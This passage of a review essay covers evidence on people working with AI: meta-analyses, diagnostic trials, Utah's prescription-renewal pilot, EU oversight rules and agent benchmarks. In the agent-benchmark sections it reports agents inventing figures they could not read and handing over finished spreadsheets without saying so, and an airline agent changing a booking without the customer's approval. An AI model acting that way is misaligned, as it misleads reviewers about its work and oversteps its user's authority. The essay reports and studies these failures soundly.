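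These experiments differ considerably from a person working with an AI agent. About 85% of the effect sizes come from decision tasks, usually single judgements such as classifying an image, and most of the AI systems are older than today's language models. A person who corrects an agent's plan at step 3 of 50 has more influence than one who accepts or rejects a label. Vaccaro and colleagues also excluded tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, because those tasks have no baseline for comparison.

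Two years later, the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents searched for studies, screened them and extracted the numbers, and will repeat the work as new studies appear. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by an effect size of 0.53, and again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35.

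The second figure is less certain than the size of the collection suggests. It comes from only 171 effect sizes in 54 experiments, because few researchers had tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The automated pipeline may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another developer checked 30 more. The model found no wrong numbers in the extracted data but agreed with only 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, mostly because it couldn't open the full text of the others. Still, the basic pattern would be wrong only if the loss were an artefact in both analyses.

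The update links better synergy to splitting a task so that the person and the AI handle different parts. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance. The new result is exploratory because the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that split the task may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Doctors with and without a language model

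In medicine, AI now often does better than doctors on written cases. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran an early trial in late 2023. They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six vignettes, or written case summaries, based on real patients. All the doctors could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who or what had produced them.

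Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, using a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. The doctors with access therefore gained almost none of its advantage. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, lists the explanations offered for this, none of which the trial tested: doctors may have prompted poorly, stuck to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. The size of GPT-4's lead is also uncertain. It was measured on three runs through six cases, and the 95% interval for its lead over the doctors without access is 2 to 30 percentage points.

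Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tried to close the gap by changing how doctors and the AI worked together. They used the same form of test with 70 doctors and a version of GPT-4 set up as a diagnostic partner. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, then entered the case and their answers into the system and received a summary of where they and the AI agreed and disagreed. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 82%, up from 75% before they consulted the AI.

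Neither group differed significantly from the AI alone, which scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. The AI's score comes from 30 sampled responses, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference. Even on the most favourable reading, the doctors approached the AI's score but did not improve on it.

Doctors who saw the AI's answer first did score 8.9% higher than the other group on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would affect a patient most. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the opposite order, to keep the reviewer from anchoring on the AI's answer. In this trial, that order may have led the AI to anchor on the doctor's answers instead. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case independently, but the transcripts suggested that the doctor's answers influenced it. A system could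 prevent this by completing its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers.

A later trial used a newer model and harder cases. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, asked 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, to diagnose complex kidney cases. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 37.2% of answers without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. The figure for GPT-5 alone was 77.1%.

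The trial also recorded what the doctors did with each suggestion. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Of 69 answers that were right at first, only one became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. Automation bias did almost no damage here, and the main problem was doctors rejecting correct suggestions. The AI group had scored 25.4% before seeing the suggestions, well below the group without AI, perhaps because some doctors made less effort on an answer they could revise. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

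| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead that doctors gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% or 90% | 47–58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% or 90% | 67–83% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

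The trials differ in cases and scoring, so the last column is only a rough comparison. It suggests that presenting the AI's opinion in a structured way helps more than giving doctors access to a chatbot. In both later trials, every doctor saw the AI's analysis, while doctors in the 2023 trial had to think of the right questions to ask.

Training may help too. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues in a lower-middle-income country, in which doctors who had taken a course in using AI scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without. *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), which appears to be the trial's registration, specifies at least ten hours of training for every participant and randomizes only access to the model. The trial therefore shows that trained doctors benefit from access, but not how much untrained doctors would have gained.

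Radiologists have also given too little weight to good advice. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one standard measure of accuracy, but its help did not improve their performance on average. Help worked best when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, while uncertain AI advice made readings worse. Rajpurkar proposed that the AI alone read the cases it is confident about and that doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. This scheme is close to the sorting scheme in the earlier arithmetic and is just as vulnerable to errors the AI makes with confidence.

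GPT-4 helped doctors more with treatment planning than with Goh and colleagues' diagnostic cases. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 doctors, half of them using GPT-4, worked through five patient-management cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, as reported in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The extra time matters in a busy clinic, although it may partly explain the higher score.

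Synergy occurs in medicine, including in one writing task where tone and trust matter. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* compared explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. Thirty healthcare professionals rated their medical validity. Explanations that the AI drafted and a doctor revised scored at least four an estimated 85.4% of the time, compared with 64.6% for doctors alone and 53.3% for the AI alone. The study is limited evidence because it used scenarios from one hospital, but it fits the meta-analysis because the task was creative and the doctors were probably better at it than the AI.

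Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians and language models and found that neither the combination nor the AI alone performed consistently better. AI help improved medical documentation, but factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. Clinicians who sign such notes have to catch those errors in well-written text.

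### Consultations and real patients

In a consultation, unlike a vignette, someone has to obtain the relevant facts. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested having Google's medical chatbot AMIE do this under a doctor's authority. AMIE questions the patient, but its instructions forbid it to give individual medical advice. It then writes up the case with a proposed diagnosis, a treatment plan and a message to the patient. A physician reviews these later and must approve the advice before it reaches the patient. This puts the check at the step where an error could first cause harm, and the physician doesn't have to sit through the conversation.

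The researchers compared AMIE with two human groups, one of primary care physicians and the other of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, on 60 simulated consultations. Both groups followed the same rules as AMIE, with a physician reviewing their work afterward. Raters judged AMIE's diagnoses and plans more accurate and appropriate, and they preferred its notes and patient messages after review. AMIE also took a fuller history. It scored higher than the human groups for eliciting every red-flag symptom (64.2%, compared with 40.0% and 51.7%), but it still missed some, and an overseer who reads only the notes may not notice a symptom that nobody asked about.

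The comparison probably favours AMIE. Doctors normally give advice as they talk to a patient, but here they had to follow a rule designed for an AI. AMIE followed it in 90.0% of consultations and the nurse practitioner and physician assistant group in 91.7%, while the physicians followed it less often. All three groups also worked under oversight, so comparing them can't show how much the overseeing doctor contributed.

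At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the AI reviews the clinician rather than the other way round. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how Penda first built decision trees into its medical records, but these could not cover the variety of cases clinicians saw, and it moved on to an early language-model assistant. The system in the study, AI Consult, checks the clinician's work at key decision points and marks likely problems yellow or red. The clinician must read a red warning before continuing but keeps the final decision. Penda designed AI Consult to interrupt rarely, to avoid alert fatigue.

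The study compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the visits, and by their ratings clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is better evidence than a vignette score because the patients were real, but the ratings depended on what clinicians had written down. AI Consult flags gaps in the notes, so some of the improvement could reflect better records of the same care.

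A randomised trial that measured patient outcomes found a smaller effect, if any. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities, where 103 clinical officers worked with or without a language model's help. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no safety problem and no clear benefit. By contrast, *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports that access to GPT-4o improved doctors' performance on vignettes in a trial with 249 participants from Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands.

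In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) report a possible reason for this difference, which they found at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. On-site physicians then examined and treated the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which ones the AI had influenced. Laboratory tests provided a further check for common conditions.

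The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. On average, however, their plans came no closer to the physicians' diagnoses and were no better at detecting the conditions tested for. The health workers were only slightly more likely to follow advice the physician would have agreed with than advice the physician would have rejected. In terms of the break-even condition, they improved some decisions and worsened others at similar rates. Academic physicians who later reviewed some of the notes saw better management of long-term risks, which may be a benefit that the other measures missed. Their review also shows how much an assessment can depend on whether the assessor has seen the patient.

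Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Bentegeac and colleagues, summarising the review, report that only 19 of the studies using real-world data were randomised trials. They also report that language models outperformed clinicians in 33% of direct comparisons, and did so less often as tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Models' high scores on vignettes are therefore a poor guide to how often they would outperform an experienced doctor at work.

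### Utah's autonomous prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot that would let an AI system from Doctronic, a New York startup, renew prescriptions without a doctor. State and federal law doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene.

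Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) and Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describe a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions. A patient confirms that she is in Utah, picks a drug from her list of past prescriptions and answers clinical questions. If the AI judges a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to her pharmacy. The pilot covers 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excludes pain medication, drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and injectables. The AI can renew only what a licensed provider has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days, and may not change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances.

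The system must escalate uncertain cases to a doctor. Doctors also review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, after which the AI handles renewals in that class by itself. Each class therefore moves from human-in-the-loop operation to delegation with escalation.

Press reports of AI prescribing "without physician involvement" were therefore premature. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the agreement only after the launch, asked for the pilot to be suspended, arguing that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of doses, side effects and interactions. The state's AI policy office replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, in which doctors reviewed every recommendation. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports this exchange and the results of the first five months.

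In those months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the remaining 9%. They thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate and 31% were too cautious.

The AI missed about a quarter of the requests that, in the doctors' own judgement, should have gone to them, which makes the 91% less reassuring. Out of every 100 requests, it correctly escalated about 19 and recommended renewal in another six or seven where the doctor wanted more information. Few of these misses would necessarily have harmed anyone, since a doctor may want a blood test for a patient who turns out to be fine, but nobody will ask for such tests once the review period ends.

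Agreement may also overstate the AI's performance. The reviewing doctors saw the AI's recommendation, which could lead to automation bias, and they relied on information it had gathered, which made a missing fact hard to notice. A stricter test would have some doctors interview the patients themselves and decide without knowing what the AI had recommended. Doctronic told regulators that its system had matched doctors' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases, but the company reviewed those cases itself, and they involved different decisions.

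The threshold of 250 reviews per class is too low to rule out rare harm. If doctors check 250 renewals and find no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate a sample of 250 would contain no dangerous renewals about 5% of the time. In a class with 10,000 renewals a year, a 1.2% rate would mean 120 dangerous prescriptions. Random checks after the threshold would narrow the uncertainty with modest extra work.

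Patients who can't get an appointment may run out of a drug they need, and Utah's officials hope the pilot will reduce missed medication and free doctors for harder cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Politico that the AI performs more checks than a typical visit and is "infinitely safer than a human doctor". The first claim may be true, but no published evidence supports the second, and the five-month results can't test either. They don't show how often one doctor would question a renewal that another had approved. If that also happens 9% of the time, the AI may be no worse than current practice.

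Critics worry most about what a short questionnaire can miss. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, says that if a patient mentioned a headache or a rash while asking for a renewal, a clinician would consider whether the drug had caused it. Others worry that people with addictions could learn which answers produce a prescription, although excluding the most commonly abused drugs reduces that risk.

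Liability is still unsettled. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, so there may be money to compensate an injured patient. But the health law scholar Michelle Mello finds the company's contract with the state unclear about its accountability if the AI's errors injure someone. She also warns that a vendor may change its system substantially after it has been accepted, without comparable scrutiny. The doctors' 250 reviews would then apply to a version no longer in use.

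### What European law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This legal category includes many systems used in medicine, hiring and public services. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop it safely. How far these measures go depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

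Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Elsewhere, supervision with a working stop button could be enough, so a system can comply without being human-in-the-loop.

The duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and would probably apply to a system like Doctronic's.

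The medical trials suggest two weaknesses in Article 14's approach. First, it names automation bias, but doctors in the kidney trial lost far more by rejecting correct advice than by accepting wrong advice. Second, it requires that an overseer be able to override the system but sets no standard for how well they do so. A hospital could therefore comply with a doctor who makes the AI's results worse. Testing the doctor on cases with known answers would reveal this, by measuring how often they correct the AI's errors and how often they replace its correct answers with wrong ones. Article 14 allows such a test but does not require it.

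### Rare harms, missing facts and responsibility

Vignette trials are too small to detect rare harms. The doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial completed 244 cases, all drawn from the same six vignettes, and the researchers excluded very rare conditions. The trial would almost certainly have missed a fatal mistake that the AI made once in a thousand patients. Even the Kenyan trial, with 9,691 patients, was too small to settle whether the AI reduced treatment failures. Reliably detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 22,000 patients, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes.

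The scoring also hides some harms. Goh and colleagues' rubric gave an incorrect next step zero points, the same as a missing one, so a plan that included a dangerous drug could score the same as one that left out a useful scan. For fields such as radiology and bail decisions, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest weighting each error by its expected harm, but few experiments do this.

Vignettes also remove much of the difficulty of diagnosis. GPT-4 scored 92% on facts that clinicians had already chosen and summarised, so its score includes some of their work. A real patient may forget to mention a drug, or describe chest pain as indigestion. An AI working alone has to notice that something is missing, and a doctor who reviews its summary can judge only the facts it collected. Goh and colleagues warn that their results don't support diagnosis by AI without a doctor's oversight.

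The kidney trial used vignettes, so its clinicians were not responsible for any patient and risked nothing by ignoring 93 correct suggestions. In a hospital, if the AI's suggestion stays in the patient's record, a doctor may have to explain in court why she overruled a correct suggestion or followed a wrong one. Depending on which she fears more, she could accept far more or far less of the AI's advice than the clinicians in the trial did. Reports of skill loss among endoscopists suggest that doctors' behaviour may also change over several years of working with AI, which a one-hour session can't measure.

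## Tests of agents working alone and with a person

In most of the medical experiments, the doctor accepted or rejected a single piece of advice. In a longer task, a person can also supply a missing fact at the start, correct a draft halfway through or refuse an action near the end. Most benchmarks for AI agents give the agent an instruction, let it run without human involvement and score the result. Researchers who want to include a person do so in three main ways.

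The cheapest test design uses a simulated user. A second language model plays the person, with instructions about what she wants, what she knows and how patiently she answers. The agent can learn some of this only by asking. Researchers can run the same task many times and change one thing, such as whether the agent may ask questions, so this design is the best at isolating causes. But it can't show whether real people would answer as the model does, and it doesn't capture how people get bored and start approving requests without reading them.

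Recruited people have real knowledge and lapses of attention, but they are expensive, so studies that use them are small and often lack a comparison group. Recorded sessions come closest to ordinary work, because professionals do their own jobs with an agent while software records the screen. A recording shows what people do with an agent's output, but not how the same job would have gone without the agent or without the person.

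The medical trials compared doctors using AI with doctors alone. Most agent tests instead compare an agent helped by a person with an agent alone, and don't measure the person alone. They can therefore show that help improves the agent's results, but they can't show augmentation or synergy.

### Early gains from adding a user

In *Collaborative Gym* (2026), Shao, Samuel and colleagues put an agent and a person in a shared workspace where both can send messages, use tools and edit the same document without waiting for a turn. The three tasks are planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a research paper and answering a question from tables of data. The researchers ran the tasks with both simulated and real users. When real users judged the results, the best collaborative agents beat their fully autonomous counterparts in 86% of comparisons on travel planning, 74% on table analysis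 and 66% on related work.

Travel planning may have gained the most because a good trip depends heavily on tastes the traveller hasn't written down. Users judged the results, so the win rates partly measure how well a result matched what someone wanted, which is hard for an agent to know if it can't ask.

Working together also caused failures that an agent can't have alone. Communication failed in 65% of the sessions with real users, such as when an agent went ahead without telling its partner. In 40%, the agent lost track of what its partner had done or how far the work had got. The collaborative agents still won most comparisons, so fixing these failures might increase their lead.

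Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues described in 2025, is a web-browsing agent that lets users edit its plan before it starts and take over the browser while it works. It also asks for approval before risky actions. The developers tested it on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps of searching and reading to answer. Working alone, it got 30.3% right. With help from a simulated user with side information about each task, it got 51.9% right, even though it asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

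These requests can explain at most half of the 21.6-point gain. The agent also relied on the simulated user for the final answer in 18% of tasks. A user with side information is like a colleague who has done the job before, and many managers know less than that about the tasks they delegate. Still, the test suggests that an agent can benefit from a well-informed person while rarely interrupting her.

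### When more help does harm

*HAS-Bench* (July 2026) has 397 tasks in six areas: retail, airline and telecom customer service, coding, research and bargaining. It takes tasks from older benchmarks and gives the simulated user something to contribute, such as a missing fact, an unstated requirement or the right to authorise an action. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played the user and was also the default judge.

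In one airline task, a customer wants to move a booking to the cheapest economy flight the next day. When the agent worked alone, it never asked which cabin she wanted, kept her in business class, and changed the booking without her permission. When it worked with her as an equal partner, it asked about the cabin and got her approval before changing anything.

The share of tasks solved by five models rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points when they moved from full automation to equal partnership with a person, the middle level of the Human Agency Scale. On the 35 tasks designed to test authorisation, the share completed without an unauthorised action rose by 26.9 points. The largest gain was on research tasks with GPT-4.1, whose success rate rose from 13.3% to 66.7%.

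Part of this gain comes from the test's design. The developers chose and adapted tasks so that the user would matter, and an agent that can't ask which cabin the customer wants has to guess. The coding and research tasks are a fairer test of autonomy because the agent has the specification or research goal from the start. The developers raised human agency a second time on these tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent, by having the simulated user volunteer relevant information at a fixed point in the task without waiting to be asked.

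Success rose from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. After the change, 27 tasks that had failed under equal partnership succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded now failed. The developers examined those 13 and found that the information had come too early, or had been redundant and distracted the agent.

The break-even condition for reviewers also applies to volunteered information, which could improve a weak agent's results but worsen a strong one's. In coding, the agent given this information solved 19 of the 55 tasks it had failed without it (35%) and failed six of the 60 it had solved (10%). In research, it solved eight of the ten tasks it had failed and failed seven of the 20 it had solved. At these rates, volunteering information would stop helping once the agent could solve about 78% of the coding tasks or 70% of the research tasks without it. These thresholds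 are rough, since each task ran only once per setting and some of the 40 changes may be chance.

The developers also tested which kind of involvement works best for which problem. They let GPT-4.1 ask questions, receive feedback on its drafts or request approval for actions, first testing each option separately and then all three together. Most rows in the table cover only tasks the agent failed under full automation, and give the share it solved once involvement was allowed. The authorisation row gives the share of tasks with no unauthorised action.

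| Problem in the task | Questions only | Feedback only | Approval only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user knows facts the agent lacks | 48% | 44% | 33% | 44% |
| A requirement is hidden | 29% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Several people want different things | 18% | 35% | 15% | 24% |
| Drafts need repeated checking | 14% | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| The goal changes during the work | 22% | 33% | 11% | 44% |
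| An action needs authorisation | 51% | 54% | 100% | 97% |

Questions helped most when information was missing at the start, and feedback helped most when people had to react to a draft. Neither was a substitute for approval. An agent that could ask questions but didn't have to get approval still took an unauthorised action in about half of the authorisation tasks. In five of the six rows, one kind of involvement did better than all three together. This comparison slightly favours the single kinds because it picks the best of three results after the fact, and some rows contain few tasks. Still, it fits the finding that extra input can distract an agent.

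The simulated user's personality had a larger effect than any of this. The developers gave the user three personalities in each area, and success differed between them by up to 63 points in bargaining, 33 in research and 22 in coding, but by less than seven in customer service. Outside customer service, these differences are far larger than the average 8.4-point gain from having a user at all. Results from tests with simulated users therefore depend heavily on the developers' assumptions about how people behave.

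### Experts with agents

In *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a problem much like the forgotten contract amendment. They built file systems for five imaginary office workers, with 20,476 files in all, including old drafts, duplicate folders and several versions of the same report. An agent has to work out which files matter and which version is current. A judge model checks the result of each of the 388 tasks against a list of criteria, 19 on average.

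On a subset of 100 tasks, the best agent met about 60% of the criteria, while twenty experts who could use agents met 80.7%. The agents' average score was about 16 points lower on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, while the experts' score was only slightly lower.

The gap of about 20 points doesn't measure the effect of collaboration, because the experts knew the field and had years of practice with messy folders, and nobody tested them without agents. If they would have scored 80% alone, the agents added only speed, or perhaps nothing, while a score of 60% alone would mean real synergy. The study does show that a person with suitable knowledge could do much better than the agents available at the time.

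The score of an agent working alone also depends on its scaffold, the software around the model. On one hard task, GLM-5.1 met 21, 12, 9 and 0 of the 25 criteria in four different scaffolds. On a task like this, changing the scaffold can matter as much as adding an expert.

A 2025 study by Upwork, a freelance marketplace, comes closer to isolating the person's contribution because the same agent tried the same job before and after feedback. The company gave agents more than 300 real jobs from its site, chosen to be simple and well defined, and had freelancers assess the results and suggest corrections. Feedback raised completion rates by up to 70%. In data science and analytics, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64% of jobs alone and 93% after feedback.

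The freelancers who gave feedback also judged the work, so the agent learned from their comments part of what it would be graded on. This is realistic, since a client who reviews a draft also judges the final version, but it may make the freelancers look more skilled than they are. Upwork also earns money from freelancers' work, so it has an interest in finding that agents need them.

### Dividing a job into steps

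In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues compared 48 human workers with several agents on 16 tasks covering data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents were 88.3% faster and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less, but they produced worse work. They wrote code for nearly everything, including design tasks that people do by eye.

Some of the poor work was hard to spot. When agents couldn't read the figures in an image, they sometimes invented plausible ones and delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning it. A person who reviews only the spreadsheet has no reason to open the original image. Delegating to the agent makes the work faster but checking it much slower, because the reviewer has to go back to the sources.

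The researchers suggest dividing such jobs by step. In one of their examples, a person did the part the agent couldn't manage and the agent did the rest. Together they took 68.7% less time than the person working alone. The saving depends on knowing which steps the agent can do reliably. For instance, a person who knows that the agent struggles with scanned receipts can type in the figures and leave the calculations to the agent, while someone who doesn't may pass on numbers the agent invented.

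Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, tested whether the person or the agent should organise their shared work. Thirty-two participants each worked with GPT-4o on either travel plans or story outlines, and did their task in two ways. In one, the participant led the work by chatting with the model. In the other, the agent planned the work and asked the participant at particular points for a preference, a judgement or permission.

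Travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy when the agent led and 72.7% when the participant led, and human raters preferred the agent-led stories. Participants also reported less mental effort on the agent-led stories, but the difference in effort on travel plans could have been due to chance. They said that in the ordinary chat they spent much of their energy writing prompts and checking results. A few felt "carried along" by the agent, and the researchers suggest adding light checkpoints to keep participants in control. The study shows how to organise collaboration on short tasks, but it had no group in which the agent worked alone, so it can't show whether those tasks needed a person.

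### What professionals do with an agent's output

For *KOLAB* (2026), Hayati, Setiani and colleagues recorded 115 hours of 50 professionals from 40 occupations working with agents on problems from their own jobs. Each problem had to require professional knowledge, take at least an hour and five steps, and end in a finished product. An earlier 2026 study, *CollabSkill*, gave professionals problems from existing datasets. Using existing problems makes it easier to compare people on the same task, but leaves out much of what professionals know about their own clients and projects.

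Annotators labelled 692 agent outputs by what the professionals did next. The professionals used 66% unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. A music producer imported a generated backing track straight into his project. An architect liked how a floor plan divided the space but rebuilt the walls in her own design software to fix the lobby. A video producer abandoned a clip because its sound was unusable. The architect's and video producer's decisions happened partly or wholly outside the chat window, where the agent couldn't see them.

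Lawyers modified 41% of outputs, about twice the share in any other field. In science and computing, professionals used 79% of outputs unchanged. These figures don't measure quality, since a professional may adopt a wrong answer through automation bias or rewrite a good paragraph to suit her taste. They also leave out any output the professional never responded to.

The figures suggest that removing the professional would be hard. Each session had about seven labelled outputs. If each output had an independent 66% chance of being acceptable as it stood, all seven would be acceptable in only about one session in 20. The true share is probably higher, because problems tend to cluster in difficult sessions. But in most sessions, an autonomous run would have carried into later steps at least one output that the professional would have changed or thrown out.

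An agent could handle this better if it knew which outputs she was likely to reject, because it could ask about those and continue with the others. Hayati and colleagues tested whether current models can predict this from the screen recording. They scored the models by their average F1 over the three outcomes. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a model's predictions are right with how many of the real cases it finds. Always predicting adoption scores 0.27. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51 on a smaller set of cases. Even when the models were shown what the professional did, they scored only 0.68 and 0.71.

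Most models missed rejections in particular. Gemini 3.8 Flash predicted adoption in 84% of cases, when the true rate was 66%. Showing the models more of the earlier work didn't reliably help. The models also couldn't tell how satisfied the professionals were. Always guessing the top rating, 5, gave a smaller average error than any model's predictions. An agent that overpredicts adoption would escalate too rarely, because it would expect people to accept work that they reject.

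The recorded sessions also had somewhat lower satisfaction ratings when the professional did other work while the agent was running. The correlation is weak (−0.24) and might only mean that people multitask more when a session is going badly. It still weakens the cost formula's assumption that the person loses nothing by doing something else while she waits.

### Partners who add little

Help is useful to an agent only if it contains something the agent lacks. In *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) tested a case where it might not. They used Collaborative Gym's table-analysis setup with 38 archaeology questions, such as the century in which copper first peaked. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, played the agent and all the simulated colleagues. Some colleagues were told to think like a data analyst or a researcher, but none had a better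 model or private facts about the question.

The agent scored 0.71 out of 1 alone, 0.68 or 0.69 with one colleague, and 0.63 with two. The larger team exchanged more messages and did more work, but its answers had weaker support in the data.

The transcripts show how agents failed to use good advice. On the copper question, the simulated data analyst asked for broader evidence and a check that the answer fitted the question. The agent kept to its own method and submitted the ninth century BCE, but the correct answer was the 35th century BCE. The workspace did not require the agent to address the request before writing its answer.

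Kotalwar and colleagues then had the team members write down, before starting, who knew what, who would check what and what evidence the answer needed. The members also chose certain actions that a particular member had to approve. With both measures, the two-colleague team's score rose from 0.63 to 0.76, although the number of messages tripled. Neither measure alone raised the score as much. With binding approval, the analyst's check on the copper question came before the calculation, and the team revised its method.

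These scores have standard errors of about 0.05 to 0.07, so the structured team may not be better than the agent alone, and the fall from 0.71 to 0.63 is also uncertain. The safest reading is that uncoordinated help can waste a lot of effort and that binding checks recover most of the loss. An analyst on a real team might know something about the excavation that isn't in the tables, and would then have more to add than a second copy of the same model. Kotalwar and colleagues also cite a test of an automated research system, again with no live people, in which intervening at selected points worked better than overseeing every step.

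### When capable agents ask for help

An agent that rarely involves a person may be ignoring useful help, or it may be right that the person has nothing to add. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, built a maze game to tell these two cases apart. The agent and a person each control a figure in the same small maze, and the team wins when either figure reaches the exit. Only one figure can move per turn, and the agent decides which. The researchers place the figures so that either the agent or the person has the shorter route, but they never tell the agent which.

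The researchers first tested four models alone. GPT 5.6 Sol, Command A+ and Qwen 3.8 27B each solved at least 98% of the mazes, while Command R solved 22%. The models then played 480 games with people. When the person's route was shorter, the three strong models gave the person the first move in 77.5% to 82.5% of games. Otherwise, they almost always moved first. Command R gave the person the first move in 42.5% of games when the person's route was shorter and in 55% when the routes were equal, so it wasn't choosing based on whose route was shorter.

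Counting how often each model involved the person would not show how well it judged when to do so. Across the three starting positions combined, Command R left the first move to the person more often than any of the strong models did, yet it was the worst at judging when to do so. The strong models kept some control over the first move by always suggesting one when they let the person choose, although she was free to ignore it.

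The evidence is limited because four of the researchers played all the human parts, and with only four models, differences other than skill could explain the pattern. The agent can also see the whole maze and count the steps on each route, which makes the judgement unusually easy. In the contract task, the manager's advantage is her memory of a dispute, which the agent can't look up. An agent that shares control well in a maze may still fail to ask her about the renewal clause. The professionals' recordings support this concern, since current models couldn't reliably predict when a person would reject their work.

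### Whether the benefit shrinks as models improve

The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tended to improve the performance of weaker AI and reduce that of stronger AI. Agents might follow the same pattern, but testing this requires running several models on the same tasks with the same kind of user. Of the studies here, *HAS-Bench* comes closest to doing this. The table shows the average share of tasks solved, with each of the six areas weighted equally.

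| Model | Alone | With a simulated user | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
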